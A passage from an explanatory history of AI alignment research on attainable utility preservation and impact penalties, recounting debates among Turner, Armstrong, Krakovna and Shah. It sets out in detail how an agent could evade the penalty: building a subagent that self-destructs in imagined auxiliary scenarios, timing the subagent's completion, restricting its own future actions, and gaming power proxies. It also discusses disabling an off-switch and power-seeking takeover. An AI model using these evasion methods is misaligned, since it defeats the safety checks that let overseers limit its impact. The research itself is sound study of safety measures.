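Sometimes a robot can get the same benefit by restricting itself. In the second grid, if the robot could lock its legs so that it could only walk straight ahead, it could not turn towards the red button and could then walk past it without penalty. More generally, according to the discussion of *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020), an agent will accept a small loss to limit what it can do later if reaching its main goal would also make an auxiliary goal easier to achieve. One commenter thought that solving this problem without reintroducing the faults of older baselines would bring researchers much closer to dealing with subagents.

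### Would better auxiliary goals help?

A commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* objected that Armstrong was attacking too simple a version of the stepwise baseline. A comparison one step ahead misses all delayed effects, with or without subagents. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, as in Turner's 2018 version, which makes the comparison after the agent has done nothing for several turns. The rollout would include whatever the subagent does in those turns.

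In the corridor, the subagent would still escape, because it never goes to the red button and the auxiliary reward is given only when the first robot gets there. The commenter blamed this on the choice of reward. The designers could choose auxiliary rewards so that any subagent would necessarily achieve at least one of them. For example, they could reward every state of the world except the one before the subagent existed. The agent would then be penalized for building a subagent, without the designers having to define what a subagent is.

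Armstrong replied that a rollout in effect turns the stepwise baseline into the baseline of never having acted, starting from the moment the subagent exists. The subagent would again have to avoid achieving the auxiliary goals but could still gain the power to achieve them. He also argued that penalizing the creation of a subagent isn't enough, because designers have to set the penalty low enough for the agent to do something useful. An intelligent subagent can control the auxiliary rewards much more finely than ordinary actions can, so building one might incur a smaller penalty than any safe way of doing the task.

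The commenter agreed that the size of the penalty mattered, but maintained that the penalty would reflect whatever the subagent did to the world during the rollout. This does limit the subagent's side effects, though it does much less to limit power that the subagent acquires and does not use on an auxiliary goal.

### How free is the subagent?

Turner welcomed the counterexample. In a comment on *Appendix*, he wrote that an agent could make the formal measure of its power stop tracking its actual power, and he called this the main open challenge in impact measurement. He still expected that someone could define an agent's own power cleanly enough to fix the problem. He compared the problem to an easy form of wireheading, caused by a design choice rather than the difficulty of specifying human values. By the end of February he had proposed using the agent's own reward as the measure.

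Flo, who summarised the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, was less sure that the subagent would be unconstrained. Having to keep the first agent's attainable utilities constant might limit it considerably. Flo also suggested that an advanced agent's attainable utility might depend mostly on which subagents it could build. If a subagent with one simple goal were easier to build than a general one, using the opportunity to build a powerful general subagent might reduce the agent's prospects for every auxiliary goal so much that the penalty would rule it out.

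Armstrong answered that the subagent has the same goal as the first agent, including the penalty, but the penalty still refers to the first agent. The subagent can therefore become arbitrarily powerful and, if the first agent's abilities drift, correct them by helping or weakening the first agent. Flo replied that weakening the first agent would incur a large penalty unless the subagent could undo the weakening. Armstrong then pointed to a more general construction, in which the subagent is unrestricted after its first turn.

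The construction assumes that the agent can build the subagent in one action and can let it see what policy the agent is following. On the next turn, the subagent checks that policy. If the agent has begun to pursue an auxiliary goal, the subagent takes itself apart and leaves everything as it would have been. Otherwise it goes to work on the primary goal. To compute the penalty, the agent has to imagine pursuing each auxiliary goal after building the subagent, and in every one of those imagined cases the subagent disappears. So for every auxiliary reward,

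Q_aux(s, build) = Q_aux(s, ∅)

and the penalty is zero, however many auxiliary rewards there are. In reality the agent does nothing from then on, and under the stepwise baseline the subagent can do as it pleases. This answers Flo's first doubt, because the subagent has to balance the agent's abilities only in situations that never arise.

Flo's second doubt is about how the agent would build such a machine, and Armstrong's argument is weaker here. A half-finished machine that the agent could still reprogram might be useful for many goals, so building it step by step could incur a penalty. Armstrong's remedy is to settle the subagent's program first, make it hard to change, and attach the legs last. He acknowledged that this part was the most open to criticism. He had worked out small examples by hand but had no proof that the method always succeeds. For the general claim, he argued that nobody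 had proved it impossible, so a superintelligent agent would probably find a way.

### The same dispute in 2018

One reader told Armstrong that his idea sounded like a comment they had left under Turner's original proposal in 2018, and Armstrong agreed. Armstrong had also argued with Turner in 2018 about a subagent designed to serve the agent's goal while keeping the penalty small. Turner replied that a subagent outside the agent's control would hinder the agent's other goals, while one it could take over would help with them, and either change would increase the penalty. Armstrong's later construction avoids both changes because the subagent's behavior depends on which goal the agent pursues.

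Armstrong's formal argument in 2018 relied on Turner's first version defining every goal as a program that scored the agent's actions and observations. If a subagent ensures that the agent observes what it would have observed anyway, then for each program that treats releasing the subagent differently from some harmless action, there is another of almost the same length with the two actions swapped. The weighted penalties for the two actions are therefore about equal, even though releasing the subagent transforms the world and the other action does nothing. Goals about the world itself would block this trick, but the robot in the corridor gets around the red button goal, which is about the world, without falsifying any observations.

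Turner's defence in 2018 was his extra rule against any action that does not improve the agent's prospects for its primary goal. Armstrong objected that a low-impact agent has to hold back, which does not serve the primary goal either. He imagined a machine that makes one paperclip on request and then asks the agent to confirm that it doesn't want any more. A restrained agent should confirm, but confirming produces no paperclips. Turner thought there should still be low-impact plans in which every step was better than doing nothing, though he accepted that the rule might be too strict.

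In the corridor, the rule would prevent the robot from building a subagent. The fastest way to the blue button is to walk to the nearest teleporter and jump, which takes three turns, and a subagent would not make this any faster. But zigzagging along the corridor would not help either until the robot is almost at the button, so the rule would also forbid that safe route, and the robot would stay where it was.

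## February 2020: using the agent's own reward as the measure

In Armstrong's corridor, the designers measured power by the ability to reach a red button, which neither robot had any reason to press. In late February 2020, near the end of *Reframing Impact*, Turner proposed measuring an agent's power by its ability to achieve the goal it actually pursues. He revised the AUP formula in four steps and assumed an agent that could instantly find the best policy for any reward.

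### Staying switched on as a stand-in for power

Turner began with the 2019 formula, which he called equation 1, and a single auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent is active and 0 otherwise. He had considered this survival reward in 2018 and still thought it a good proxy for power. Money, spare copies and control of the planet would all help an agent stay switched on, so the penalty discourages the agent from acquiring them. He also suggested a longer comparison, in which the effect of acting and then waiting a week is measured against the effect of only waiting a week. He thought the penalty would then register the gain in power in all the classic stories of AI catastrophe.

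However, an agent that searches hard for plans with a large primary reward and a small penalty will favour any plan that increases its power without changing its survival prospects. Turner's example is a machine that watches the agent and, if the agent starts to pursue survival for its own sake, holds it to the survival prospects it had before. Otherwise the machine leaves it alone. This machine controls what the agent can do, unlike the deceptive device from 2018, which controlled what the agent observed.

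Suppose a paperclip-making agent's attainable utility after doing nothing would be 10 for survival and 5 for paperclips. Instead, it builds the machine and takes over the steel industry, which raises the paperclip figure to 500 and leaves the survival figure at 10. With survival as the measure, the penalty is λ × 0/10, or zero. If the designers had used paperclips instead, the penalty would have been λ × 495/5, or 99λ.

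### Measuring power by the goal itself

Turner's first repair was therefore to use the primary reward as the auxiliary reward. This gives equation 2, the first form of own-reward AUP:

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ · |Q_R(s,a) − Q_R(s,∅)| / Q_R(s,∅)

An agent with the goal R seeks power to get more R. Turner argued that if the agent always incurs a penalty for becoming better at getting R, it has no reason to seek power. The watching machine no longer helps either, because the agent cannot improve its prospects for R while keeping them unchanged.

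Turner then considered an objection. The agent maximises R minus the penalty, and not R itself, so perhaps it could greatly increase its prospects for the combined quantity while its prospects for R barely moved. Let V_AUP(s) stand for the most AUP reward the agent can expect from state s, and V_R(s) for the most primary reward. Turner answered that V_R(s) is at least as large as V_AUP(s) in every state. The proof is short. The penalty is never negative, so the best policy for AUP reward earns at least as much R as it earns AUP reward, and the best policy for R earns at least as much R as that. (Equation 2 also needs Q_R(s,∅) to be positive, or the penalty would turn into a bonus.)

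The inequality is correct, but it only puts an upper limit on V_AUP. Suppose V_R is 10 in two neighbouring states, while V_AUP is 4 in the first and 9 in the second. By moving from the first to the second, the agent more than doubles what it can get on the objective it is actually maximising. The penalty is zero, because V_R is the same as if the agent had stayed put. Turner acknowledged in a footnote that V_AUP could still rise as far as V_R, and wrote that this did not strike him as a big deal.

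This matters more if V_R is high from the start. It probably is for a superhuman agent, because V_R reflects the best plan available, including any plan for taking over the world. Such an agent could greatly increase V_AUP just by freeing itself from future penalties.

### Three adjustments

The next repair made the penalty less strict. An action value has two parts, the immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows:

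Q_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · V_next(a)

V_next(a) is the average of V_R over the states that might follow action a. Because equation 2 compares whole action values, it penalises the agent for making one paperclip from wire already on the bench, even if this does nothing for its future prospects. Equation 3 leaves out the immediate reward:

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ · |V_next(a) − V_next(∅)| / Q_R(s,∅)

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out that this is safe only if it is safe to maximise R one step at a time. If a single action could bring both a huge immediate reward and a disaster, equation 3 would not discourage the agent from taking it.

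Equation 4 changes the denominator. On a scale from 0 to 1, Turner guessed, an agent might raise its attainable utility from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably mean taking power away from people. The second gain is the more dangerous but the smaller of the two, and equation 3 shrinks it further, because the denominator grows as the agent becomes more powerful. Turner also thought that locking a superintelligent agent in a box would barely reduce its best-case prospects, so small differences in attainable utility have to count. He therefore divided by the cost of doing nothing for one step instead of acting optimally:

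R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ · |V_next(a) − V_next(∅)| / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s,∅))

If doing nothing is already optimal, the denominator is zero, and Turner would simply have the agent do nothing.

This also helps when shutdown is some time away and a one-step comparison shows almost no gain from disabling the switch now, as in the 2019 tests. Equation 4 divides that tiny gain by another tiny number, so the penalty no longer vanishes.

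Finally, Turner stopped penalising losses. Mild policies usually leave the agent with worse prospects for R than the best policy would, and a penalty on losses would discourage exactly these. The result is equation 5:

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ · max(V_next(a) − V_next(∅), 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s,∅))

In this invented example, a robot has one chance to expand its workshop and loses that chance if it does anything else. Doing nothing gives no reward and leads to a state worth 10. We set γ = 0.9. The last four columns give the penalties as multiples of λ.

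| Action | Reward now | V_next | Eq. 2 | Eq. 3 | Eq. 4 | Eq. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a paperclip from ordinary wire | 0.5 | 10 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make one from the last of the silver wire | 0.5 | 9.8 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Expand the workshop | 0 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Expanding is the best action for R, so V_R(s) is 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, while Q_R(s,∅) is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The denominator in equation 5 is therefore 0.9. The numerator is 11 − 10 = 1, so the penalty is λ × 1/0.9, or about 1.11λ.

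Turner wrote that the penalty is generally no larger than λ, but in this example it is slightly larger. The denominator includes the discount factor and the numerator does not, so whenever the best action gives the same immediate reward as doing nothing, its penalty is λ/γ. The size of the gain doesn't affect the penalty as long as the action remains the best one. If expanding the workshop led to a state worth 10.6 instead of 11, the penalty would still be 1.11λ.

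The penalty can also be well above λ when the best action means giving up reward now for more later. If doing nothing gave a reward of 0.5 in the example, Q_R(s,∅) would be 9.5, the denominator would be 0.4, and the penalty for expanding would be 2.5λ. Equation 5 therefore penalizes investment most heavily, whether or not it is dangerous.

### The off-switch check

Turner reported one check of equation 5, in Correction, the 2019 grid where the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch. *Attainable Utility Preservation*, an earlier post in the series, puts the grid at about 19 states. With equation 1 and a one-step comparison, the agent disabled the switch and finished the level at any penalty strength λ up to 1. With equation 5 it did so only at λ up to 0.125, so it accepted shutdown over a much wider range of penalty strengths.

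The reason for the improvement is less encouraging. Nearly all of equation 1's penalty came from finishing the level. Equation 5 doesn't penalize finishing, but it does penalize the optimal steps before the goal. The penalty for each of these steps is about λ, because Correction has almost no discounting and its only reward is 1 at the end. On a route with eight such steps, the total penalty would equal the reward when λ is roughly 1/8 (0.125).

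The threshold may therefore depend more on the length of the route than on the off-switch. If so, an agent with an eight-step route and no off-switch would give up at about the same λ. Turner left open whether equation 5 would produce the mild behaviour he wanted in richer environments, and said experiments could test this.

### Choosing the penalty strength

Turner still wanted designers to start with a high λ and lower it gradually, and in an earlier post he had worked out when this is safe. A plan's utility is its score on the primary reward, and its impact is its total discounted penalty before multiplying by λ. The agent picks the plan with the highest utility minus λ times impact.

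Suppose a reasonable plan has a utility of 0.5 and an impact of 1, a catastrophic plan has a utility of 1 and an impact of 10, and doing nothing scores zero on both. The agent does nothing while λ is above 0.5. Below that it prefers the reasonable plan, until λ falls below (1 − 0.5)/(10 − 1), or about 0.056, when it switches to the catastrophic one. Designers who lower λ in small steps would see the reasonable plan long before they reached the dangerous range. If the catastrophic plan had an impact of only 2, the agent would go straight from doing nothing to the catastrophic plan as λ fell below 0.5, and no range of λ would produce the reasonable plan.

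The safety of the procedure therefore depends on the gap in impact. In Turner's example of a sufficient gap, the penalty on catastrophic plans was at least ten times the penalty on the most impactful plan the designers would want. He proved that a large enough gap leaves a safety margin even if the designers have no complete list of the available plans, but he did not prove that equation 5 produces such a gap. In the workshop example, a plan that captured a tenth of the available gain at each step would get a tenth of the penalty, so such a gap is possible. But if a harmless plan is the best one available, its steps get the full penalty.

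The starting value also matters, because we can't tell from a margin expressed as a ratio whether the first setting is safe. Turner suggested starting with an allowance as small as the impact of making one paperclip and increasing it by that amount each time. *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation* had already reported experimental support for loosening the penalty step by step, but its experiments used auxiliary rewards, not equation 5.

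One reader noticed that the new denominator might let an agent shrink its penalty. If an extremely good action is available, doing nothing forgoes a lot of reward, so the denominator is large and the penalty for any smaller gain is small. Suppose the robot in the workshop could also reach a state worth 110. The denominator would rise from 0.9 to 90, and the penalty for expanding the workshop would fall from 1.11λ to about 0.01λ. The reader suggested that an agent might create such situations on purpose, for instance by sacrificing its ability to colonise distant galaxies to gain total control of the Milky Way with little penalty.

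Turner replied that this might not arise if rewards stay between 0 and 1 and reasonable plans can earn at least about 20% of the maximum. He was unsure what would happen if reasonable plans were expected to earn very little. He also said that the denominator was the one change that did not follow directly from the idea of AUP. He had looked for a scaling that made sense in many situations and that an agent could not easily manipulate.

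Nayebi's later paper, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, avoids this kind of tuning by combining five objectives in strict order of priority. Low impact, measured by a version of AUP, ranks above the task reward. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for a failure on a higher objective. A designer who uses this ordering still needs a measure of impact that the agent cannot game.

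### An agent that restricts itself

Turner thought that equation 2 would rule out tricks like Armstrong's. Suppose the agent builds a subagent that makes all of the agent's future actions no better than doing nothing, so the penalty is always zero. The agent would then have destroyed its own ability to do better at its primary goal, and Turner asked why it would build such a subagent.

Armstrong replied that the subagent only has to cripple the first agent and can then maximise R on its own. The first agent still receives the reward, as it did in the corridor, and avoids any further penalty by doing nothing.

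Building the subagent might still incur a penalty, because each turn of work brings a large reward closer. A reader called Ofer had found a way around this, and Turner printed Armstrong's version of it at the end of his post. The agent programs the subagent to behave differently depending on when it is finished. Suppose building takes three turns:

- **Finished on turn 3:** the subagent restrains the first agent for turn 4, then starts maximising R on turn 5.
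- **Finished on turn 4, after one pause:** the subagent starts maximising R on turn 5 straight away.

Whether the agent continues or pauses, the subagent starts work on turn 5. V_next is the same for building as for doing nothing at every stage, so the numerator of the penalty is zero. The agent loses one turn but permanently avoids the penalty.

The argument assumes that building the subagent is close to optimal for R. If it were exactly optimal, pausing would be optimal too, the denominator would be zero, and Turner's special rule would make the agent do nothing. If some action is slightly better than building, the denominator is positive and the penalty for building is zero.

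Armstrong later diagnosed the problem more generally. The penalty depends on V_R, which is defined by what the agent could do in future. An agent that can place arbitrary restrictions on its own future actions can therefore redefine V_R, and with it the penalty. Building a subagent is one clear way to do this. Odysseus similarly restricted his own future actions when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they passed the sirens.

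Turner basically agreed, and wondered whether some design would give the agent no incentive to restrict itself. One reader suspected that the problem came from the underlying model, which treats an agent as separate from its environment, when a real agent is part of the world and can alter itself. Turner found this plausible, and it was one reason he thought it somewhat more likely than not that the problem had no clean solution, though he said he had not yet thought very hard about it.

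Another suggestion was to replace the no-op baseline with a randomly chosen action. Turner had written in his post that this would work as well, provided that the action did not systematically help the agent gain attainable utility for R. A reader asked whether the change would stop the subagent trick, since the first agent could no longer avoid the penalty by standing still. Turner was wary because an agent that could predict the random action might move to a state where that action was nearly optimal, and then incur no penalty for choosing something almost as good. The designers could instead use the average result over all the random choices, but neither he nor the reader worked out whether an agent could get around that version.

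Turner and Armstrong also disagreed about what past problems with impact measures implied for this one. Turner noted that people had repeatedly announced that some flaw doomed AUP, and that each had turned out to be a design choice he could change. He cited Laplace's rule of succession, a formula that estimates the chance of another success from past results, and said he would be surprised if this flaw proved fatal. Armstrong replied that people had also repeatedly claimed to have an impact measure that worked, and that he had always found a way to break it, so the same rule supported him.

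Armstrong admitted that his scepticism was partly a feeling he could not put into mathematics. He also said, in AUP's favour, that this counterexample had been harder to find than usual and that he had not expected any part of the method to survive. He hoped AUP could be made to work for superintelligent agents, but did not expect it.

### Harm that gains the agent nothing

Victoria Krakovna, who had proposed relative reachability, thought Turner had given up one of AUP's main strengths. Randomly chosen goals cover a range of outcomes, some of which people probably care about. The agent's own reward lacks this coverage, because a designer needs an impact penalty only when that reward is a poor match for what people want.

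Krakovna's example was an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory and earns reward for each one. If it carelessly let a virus escape, the virus could kill most of humanity without making the AI any better at designing more. Own-reward AUP would penalize the AI for reading biology textbooks, which make it better at its job, but not for causing the pandemic. Krakovna noted that pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change could all be catastrophic without anyone taking over the world.

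Krakovna also expected the method to do badly in SafeLife, where an agent can destroy green patterns that nobody can replace. The good results in SafeLife came from the learned auxiliary reward that Turner and colleagues used, so they are not evidence for equation 5. She worried that readers of the series might miss this. Turner said he had clearly separated the versions, and agreed that the new one would perform poorly there.

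However, he regarded that as a different problem. In SafeLife, anyone can act on the world only through the agent, so it preserves people's abilities by preserving its own. The catastrophic convergence conjecture concerns a world with other agents, where the main danger is that one of them takes power from the rest. Turner suggested that a sufficiently intelligent agent would avoid breaking vases as long as people had power over it, because it would know that breaking them would get it into trouble. He had therefore set out to address power-seeking first.

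Rohin Shah, who wrote about Turner's series for the *Alignment Newsletter*, restated Krakovna's objection as a missing step in the argument. To prevent a catastrophe, the penalty has to protect people's ability to get what they want, but Equation 5 limits the agent's ability to get what it wants, which is assumed to be different. The formula could still protect people by keeping the agent's power low, since they might then be able to pursue their own goals about as well as if the agent did not exist. Shah doubted that it would keep the agent's power low unless λ was so high that the agent did nothing.

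Krakovna had the same doubt. The primary reward encourages the agent to get more R, while the penalty discourages it from gaining the ability to do so, so she expected the agent either to do nothing or to maximise R as usual, depending on λ. She proposed a test in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. Own-reward AUP would pass if some value of λ produced the first behaviour, and fail if changing λ only switched the agent between the other two. Turner's only evidence was the check in Correction, which she considered far from sufficient.

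### A charge for every good move

Shah supported his doubts with a mathematical argument about a deterministic world in which reward depends only on the state and some action is always better than doing nothing. Each step along the optimal path incurs a penalty of exactly λ/γ, as expanding the workshop did. Shah concluded that the total penalty is infinite and that, whatever the task, the agent can never follow the optimal policy for the rest of time.

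This overstates the result, because his sum leaves the penalties undiscounted. If the agent discounts them as it does rewards, they add up to λ/(γ(1 − γ)), or about 11.1λ for γ = 0.9. An agent that could earn 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10, would still score higher than one that earned nothing if λ were below 0.9. But Shah's main complaint holds. The penalty for each optimal step is the same whether the optimal policy takes over the world or tidies a shelf, so it is hard to see how the penalty measures power.

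He then replaced the denominator with a constant, in case the unusual scaling was to blame, and assumed that doing nothing leaves the world exactly as it is. Along any path on which no action is worse than doing nothing, each step's penalty is λ times the rise in V_R. When he added these up over the whole path, most of the terms combined, and the formula turned out to be equivalent to giving the agent this reward in each state it reaches:

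R(s) − k · V_R(s)

Here k is the constant λ(1 − γ)/γ. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the penalty is about 1.1 each time the agent is in a state with a V_R of 10. The penalty therefore discourages the agent from reaching a state in proportion to how good that state is for R.

Shah thought own-reward AUP was closer to two older ideas, satisficers and quantilizers, than to a measure of power. A satisficer is an agent that settles for an outcome that is good enough. A quantilizer takes possible actions from a trusted source, such as the actions a person might take, ranks them by how well they serve its goal, and picks at random from the top few per cent. Both limit how hard an agent optimises, but neither measures what it gains. Shah preferred either to own-reward AUP because they are simpler and easier to understand. They are not necessarily easier to build, though. In a discussion on Forethought's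 newsletter, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

Another reader showed how this kind of penalty could apply to ordinary foresight. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 1 on every turn without changing anything, or follow a three-turn plan that gives a reward of 5 on the last turn and nothing before. If the agent barely discounts the future, it receives a penalty of about λ for each of the two preparatory steps, so the plan is worth about 5 − 2λ. Collecting the small rewards is worth 3 and incurs no penalty. The agent therefore ignores the better plan whenever λ is above 1, even if it requires no resources that would be useful for anything else. Turner agreed that this was a problem.

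Shah and Turner also disagreed about whether the idea itself makes sense. Shah did not see how an agent could optimise for something over time without becoming more able to optimise for it, except by grabbing whatever reward was immediately available. Turner compared the idea to telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month, but that he will be fired if he increases production capacity or upgrades the machines. The manager could still plan ahead and prevent problems.

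Shah answered that the instruction is clear only because it names the forbidden actions. He was unsure whether it would also forbid repairing a broken machine, making the workers stay longer, or finding a different supplier of steel to reduce defects. He found it even harder to say what it would mean to cure cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer. Turner called these good questions but still thought the idea had some merit.

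### Turner's estimates

Turner told one critic that he did not consider equation 5 safe for an advanced AI and that nobody should put it in one. When he finished the series, he published his credences, meaning how likely he thought various claims were to be true:

| Claim | Credence |
|---|---|
| A simple formula exists for an objective that avoids catastrophe | 25% |
| For superhuman agents, penalising gains in ability at the agent's own goal is better than penalising gains at other goals | 65% |
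| Some version of AUP solves side effects for an extremely wide class of real-world tasks, for agents below human level | 65% |
| The catastrophic convergence conjecture is true | 70% |
| Agents trained by powerful reinforcement learning on arbitrary rewards generally try to take over the world | 75% |
| Idealised AUP prevents catastrophe, if the conjecture is true | 85% |

Multiplying the 70% by the 85% gives a chance of just under 60% that the conjecture is true and idealised AUP prevents catastrophe. Turner was far more confident in the idea than in anyone's ability to write it down, since he gave only a 25% chance that a simple formula for preventing catastrophe exists.

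Turner later changed his mind about the second claim. Another reader asked how an agent using these equations could do anything that took more than one step. Turner replied that he now thought it was worse to penalise gains in the agent's own attainable utility than gains in its average attainable utility over many goals. He still thought there might be a good way to penalise an agent for becoming more able to pursue its own goal, but he did not think equation 5 was one, because it penalised the agent for moving towards its objective.

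## Spring 2020: can an agent with perfect beliefs gain power?

Every version of AUP assumes that an agent's actions can change how much it can achieve. In spring 2020, while reviewing Turner's series, Rohin Shah argued that a perfect planner's actions never change this, at least under the series' opening definition of impact. Such an agent knows from the start everything it will ever be able to do, so nothing that happens later can add to it.

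### Impact as a change of mind

Turner had reached his definition by asking what makes an event feel like a big deal. In *Attainable Utility Theory*, an early post in *Reframing Impact*, he answered that people feel impacted when their beliefs change about how well they can get what they want. He asked readers to imagine living in a maze with the single goal of reaching a certain tile. Losing access to the tile is a huge setback, but it only feels like one to somebody who understands the rules well enough to see what has happened.

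One reader thought this left something out. When a passenger announces an address, a taxi driver's plans for the next half hour change completely, even if the driver has no preference between destinations. Turner replied that the driver has learned something but can still get what he wants as well as before, so the announcement has no impact in Turner's sense. Another reader imagined the destruction of a distant alien planet where joy and suffering balanced exactly and which nobody could ever have influenced. The reader expected the news to feel momentous, but Turner considered it only a new fact.

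The AUP formulas assume that the agent would follow the best policy, but Turner noted elsewhere in the series that people's sense of what they can get is closer to a prediction of what they will do. A burglar could open a safe by dialling the right numbers, but he doesn't expect to because he doesn't know them. If he finds the combination, his chances improve, although the best sequence of movements hasn't changed. An agent that always finds the best policy and knows where it leads expects to get what that policy would achieve.

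### Why a perfect planner is never surprised

Turner identified the feeling of impact with a quantity from reinforcement learning called the temporal-difference error. It compares what an agent expected in state s with what it expects one step later, in state s′, after receiving a reward R:

error = R + γ · V(s′) − V(s)

A positive error means things are going better than the agent expected. If the world is deterministic and the agent follows the best policy, the error is zero at every step. The agent knew what reward it would get and where it would end up, so V(s) already equals R + γ · V(s′).

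Suppose a robot is three moves from a button that gives a reward of 1, and γ = 1. The robot values every state on the way at 1, so the measured change is 0 on each move. When it presses the button, the value of future reward drops to 0, but the robot has now received the reward, so the total is still 1. The figures would be the same if the robot seized a steelworks on its second move, because it had counted on doing so from the beginning.

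Shah used a deterministic world because the point is easiest to see there. Turner added that chance makes no difference on average. Suppose a door has an even chance of opening, and the robot must get through it to earn a reward of 1. The robot's attainable utility is 0.5 beforehand and either 1 or 0 afterwards, so it is equally likely to rise or fall by 0.5. An agent's expectation today is the average of the expectations it might have tomorrow, weighted by their probabilities. Turner called this the conservation of expected attainable utility.

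A penalty on the expected change would therefore be zero for everything an optimal agent does. The designers could instead penalise the size of each change regardless of direction, which would give an average penalty of 0.5λ for trying the door. But this penalty measures how much uncertainty an action resolves, so it would be 0.5λ for a harmless gamble and zero for a takeover that was certain to succeed.

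Turner saw the same difficulty in ordinary talk about power. He asked what we are comparing an agent with when we think it is gaining power, since in a sense it had that power all along and we have only now realised it. He still thought the formal definition of power was correct, but he became more pessimistic about finding a clean way to formalise "don't gain power". He suspected that people use a rough rule of thumb to judge that someone else is becoming more powerful. Shah agreed, and suggested looking at worlds with several agents, where an agent cannot be "larger" than its environment and so cannot have perfectly calibrated beliefs about what will happen.

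Shah did not expect anyone to build a truly optimal agent, and a real agent would sometimes be surprised. But the problem grows as agents improve. Suppose a mediocre planner thinks a takeover has a 60% chance of getting it a reward of 1, while a better planner puts the chance at 99%. If the takeover succeeds, the mediocre planner revises its expectation by 0.4 and the better one by only 0.01. A penalty on these revisions would therefore be smaller for the planner that is more likely to succeed.

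### Proxies and "dumber" beliefs

In issue 91 of the *Alignment Newsletter*, Shah wrote that ensuring AI systems do not seek power was a reasonable plan, and he thought it might become an important part of AI alignment. He objected that Turner had tried to carry out the plan for optimal agents, whose expectations do not change. He concluded that the formulas get around this either by using proxies for power, which an agent can game, or by measuring power against "dumber" beliefs, which fails to use the AI system's understanding of the world.

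An auxiliary reward is a proxy of this kind. The agent isn't following the best policy for the auxiliary reward, so its ability to earn that reward can rise and fall even if it foresees every step. Shah liked AUP mainly for this reason. He told Turner in a comment that the proxy seemed to depart from our intuitive notion of power only in very weird circumstances or when an agent was optimising against it. That ruled out the proxy for a superintelligent agent, since Armstrong's subagents had shown how such an agent might optimise against it, but Shah thought the idea could still be useful in other ways.

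Shah's example of dumber beliefs was what the agent would expect if it had to do nothing, or act at random, for some number of steps before returning to the best policy. He called the idea very fuzzy and expected its effect to depend heavily on the environment.

Comparison with a no-op already works this way, because it supposes that the agent wastes a step, which an optimal agent would not do if the step mattered. The example of the robot on its way to the button shows how this produces a measured change where there was none before, and why the size of that change depends on the environment. Suppose the button stops working after a certain number of moves. The table gives the size of the measured change on each move, still with γ = 1.

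| When the button stops working | Compared with the previous state | Compared with one idle step | Compared with two idle steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 moves | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After 4 moves | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a limit of three moves, the robot would lose the whole reward if it idled once, so the difference is 1 on each move and 3 over the journey. With a limit of four, it could idle once and still arrive in time. It never uses the spare move, so the difference stays at 0. If the reference were a random step in one of four directions, it would be the right step a quarter of the time, so the difference on the first move under the three-move limit would be 0.75.

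The robot takes the same three steps and gains the same thing in every row. Only how long it could wait and still make that gain varies. If the button gave it control of every steelworks in the country and worked indefinitely, an optimal robot would know exactly what it was about to gain, but the penalty would not reflect that gain, because the robot would lose nothing by idling for one step. A discount factor below 1 makes waiting slightly worse, so some difference would appear, but its size would still depend on how much the robot lost by waiting.

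Own-reward AUP has no auxiliary rewards, so Shah thought it had mostly lost the benefit of the proxy. That left only the comparison with dumber beliefs, and perhaps a tendency to collect rewards sooner.

### Averages over many goals

Shah at first took the objection further. On a podcast that spring, he said that even under the formal definition of power, an agent with extremely good beliefs always has the same power. Krakovna pointed out the problem with this claim, and Shah corrected himself in writing.

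A simple example with one-way doors shows the mistake. A robot stands in a hall between a red room and a blue room, and whichever room it enters, the door will lock behind it permanently. Its designers consider two goals, reaching the red room and reaching the blue room, each worth 1 if achieved. In the hall, the robot could achieve either, so its average attainable utility is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The robot's own goal is to reach the red room. Once it enters, it can no longer reach the blue room, so the average falls to (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

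The robot knew all this before it moved, and its average attainable utility halved anyway. Its prospects for its own goal alone were 1 in the hall and, counting the reward, still 1 in the red room. Shah therefore limited his claim to impact measured by the agent's own goal. An optimal agent's power, averaged over many goals, can change because the agent can act irreversibly. The objection also doesn't apply to the 2019 form of AUP or to relative reachability. They are meant to limit the agent's effect on what people want, which can change while the agent's own prospects stay the same. Shah said the episode still left him slightly more pessimistic about other impact penalties.

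In the door example the agent loses power, whereas the penalty is mainly there to stop it from gaining power. Here more of the objection survives than Shah's correction suggests. Suppose the world is deterministic, no reward is negative and γ = 1. Anything the agent could achieve from the next state it can already achieve from the present one, by taking the step and carrying on. So for every goal,

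V(s) ≥ V(s′)

and the average over all goals can fall from one state to the next but can never rise. This is an exact version of Turner's remark that the agent always had the power.

With a discount factor below 1, the same reasoning gives V(s) ≥ γ · V(s′), so average attainable utility can grow by at most a factor of 1/γ per step, an increase of about 11% for γ = 0.9 and 1% for γ = 0.99. Even if the agent could capture the world's steel industry in one step, its average attainable utility would rise by no more than this, because the previous state's value already included nearly all of that opportunity.

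Comparing the action with a no-op can reveal a larger gain, but only if the opportunity is about to disappear. Suppose the robot is outside the hall, whose outer door is about to lock. It can reach the red room by another route, but it can reach the blue room only through the hall. Its average attainable utility is 1 if it goes in now and 0.5 if it idles, so the measured gain is 0.5. If the outer door stays open, the gain is 0.

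### Whose expectations should count?

Krakovna also disputed Shah's reading of Turner. She said "change in my ability to get what I want" does not specify a baseline for measuring the change. Shah had used the previous state as the baseline and had kept the sign of the change, which she called a nonstandard choice. The AUP penalty uses the stepwise baseline and an absolute value. Under that definition, an optimal agent can have nonzero impact, as the robot with only three moves shows. Krakovna regarded AUP and relative reachability as approximations to the change in people's ability to get what they want. Nobody can write down what people want, so the methods use a range of other goals instead.

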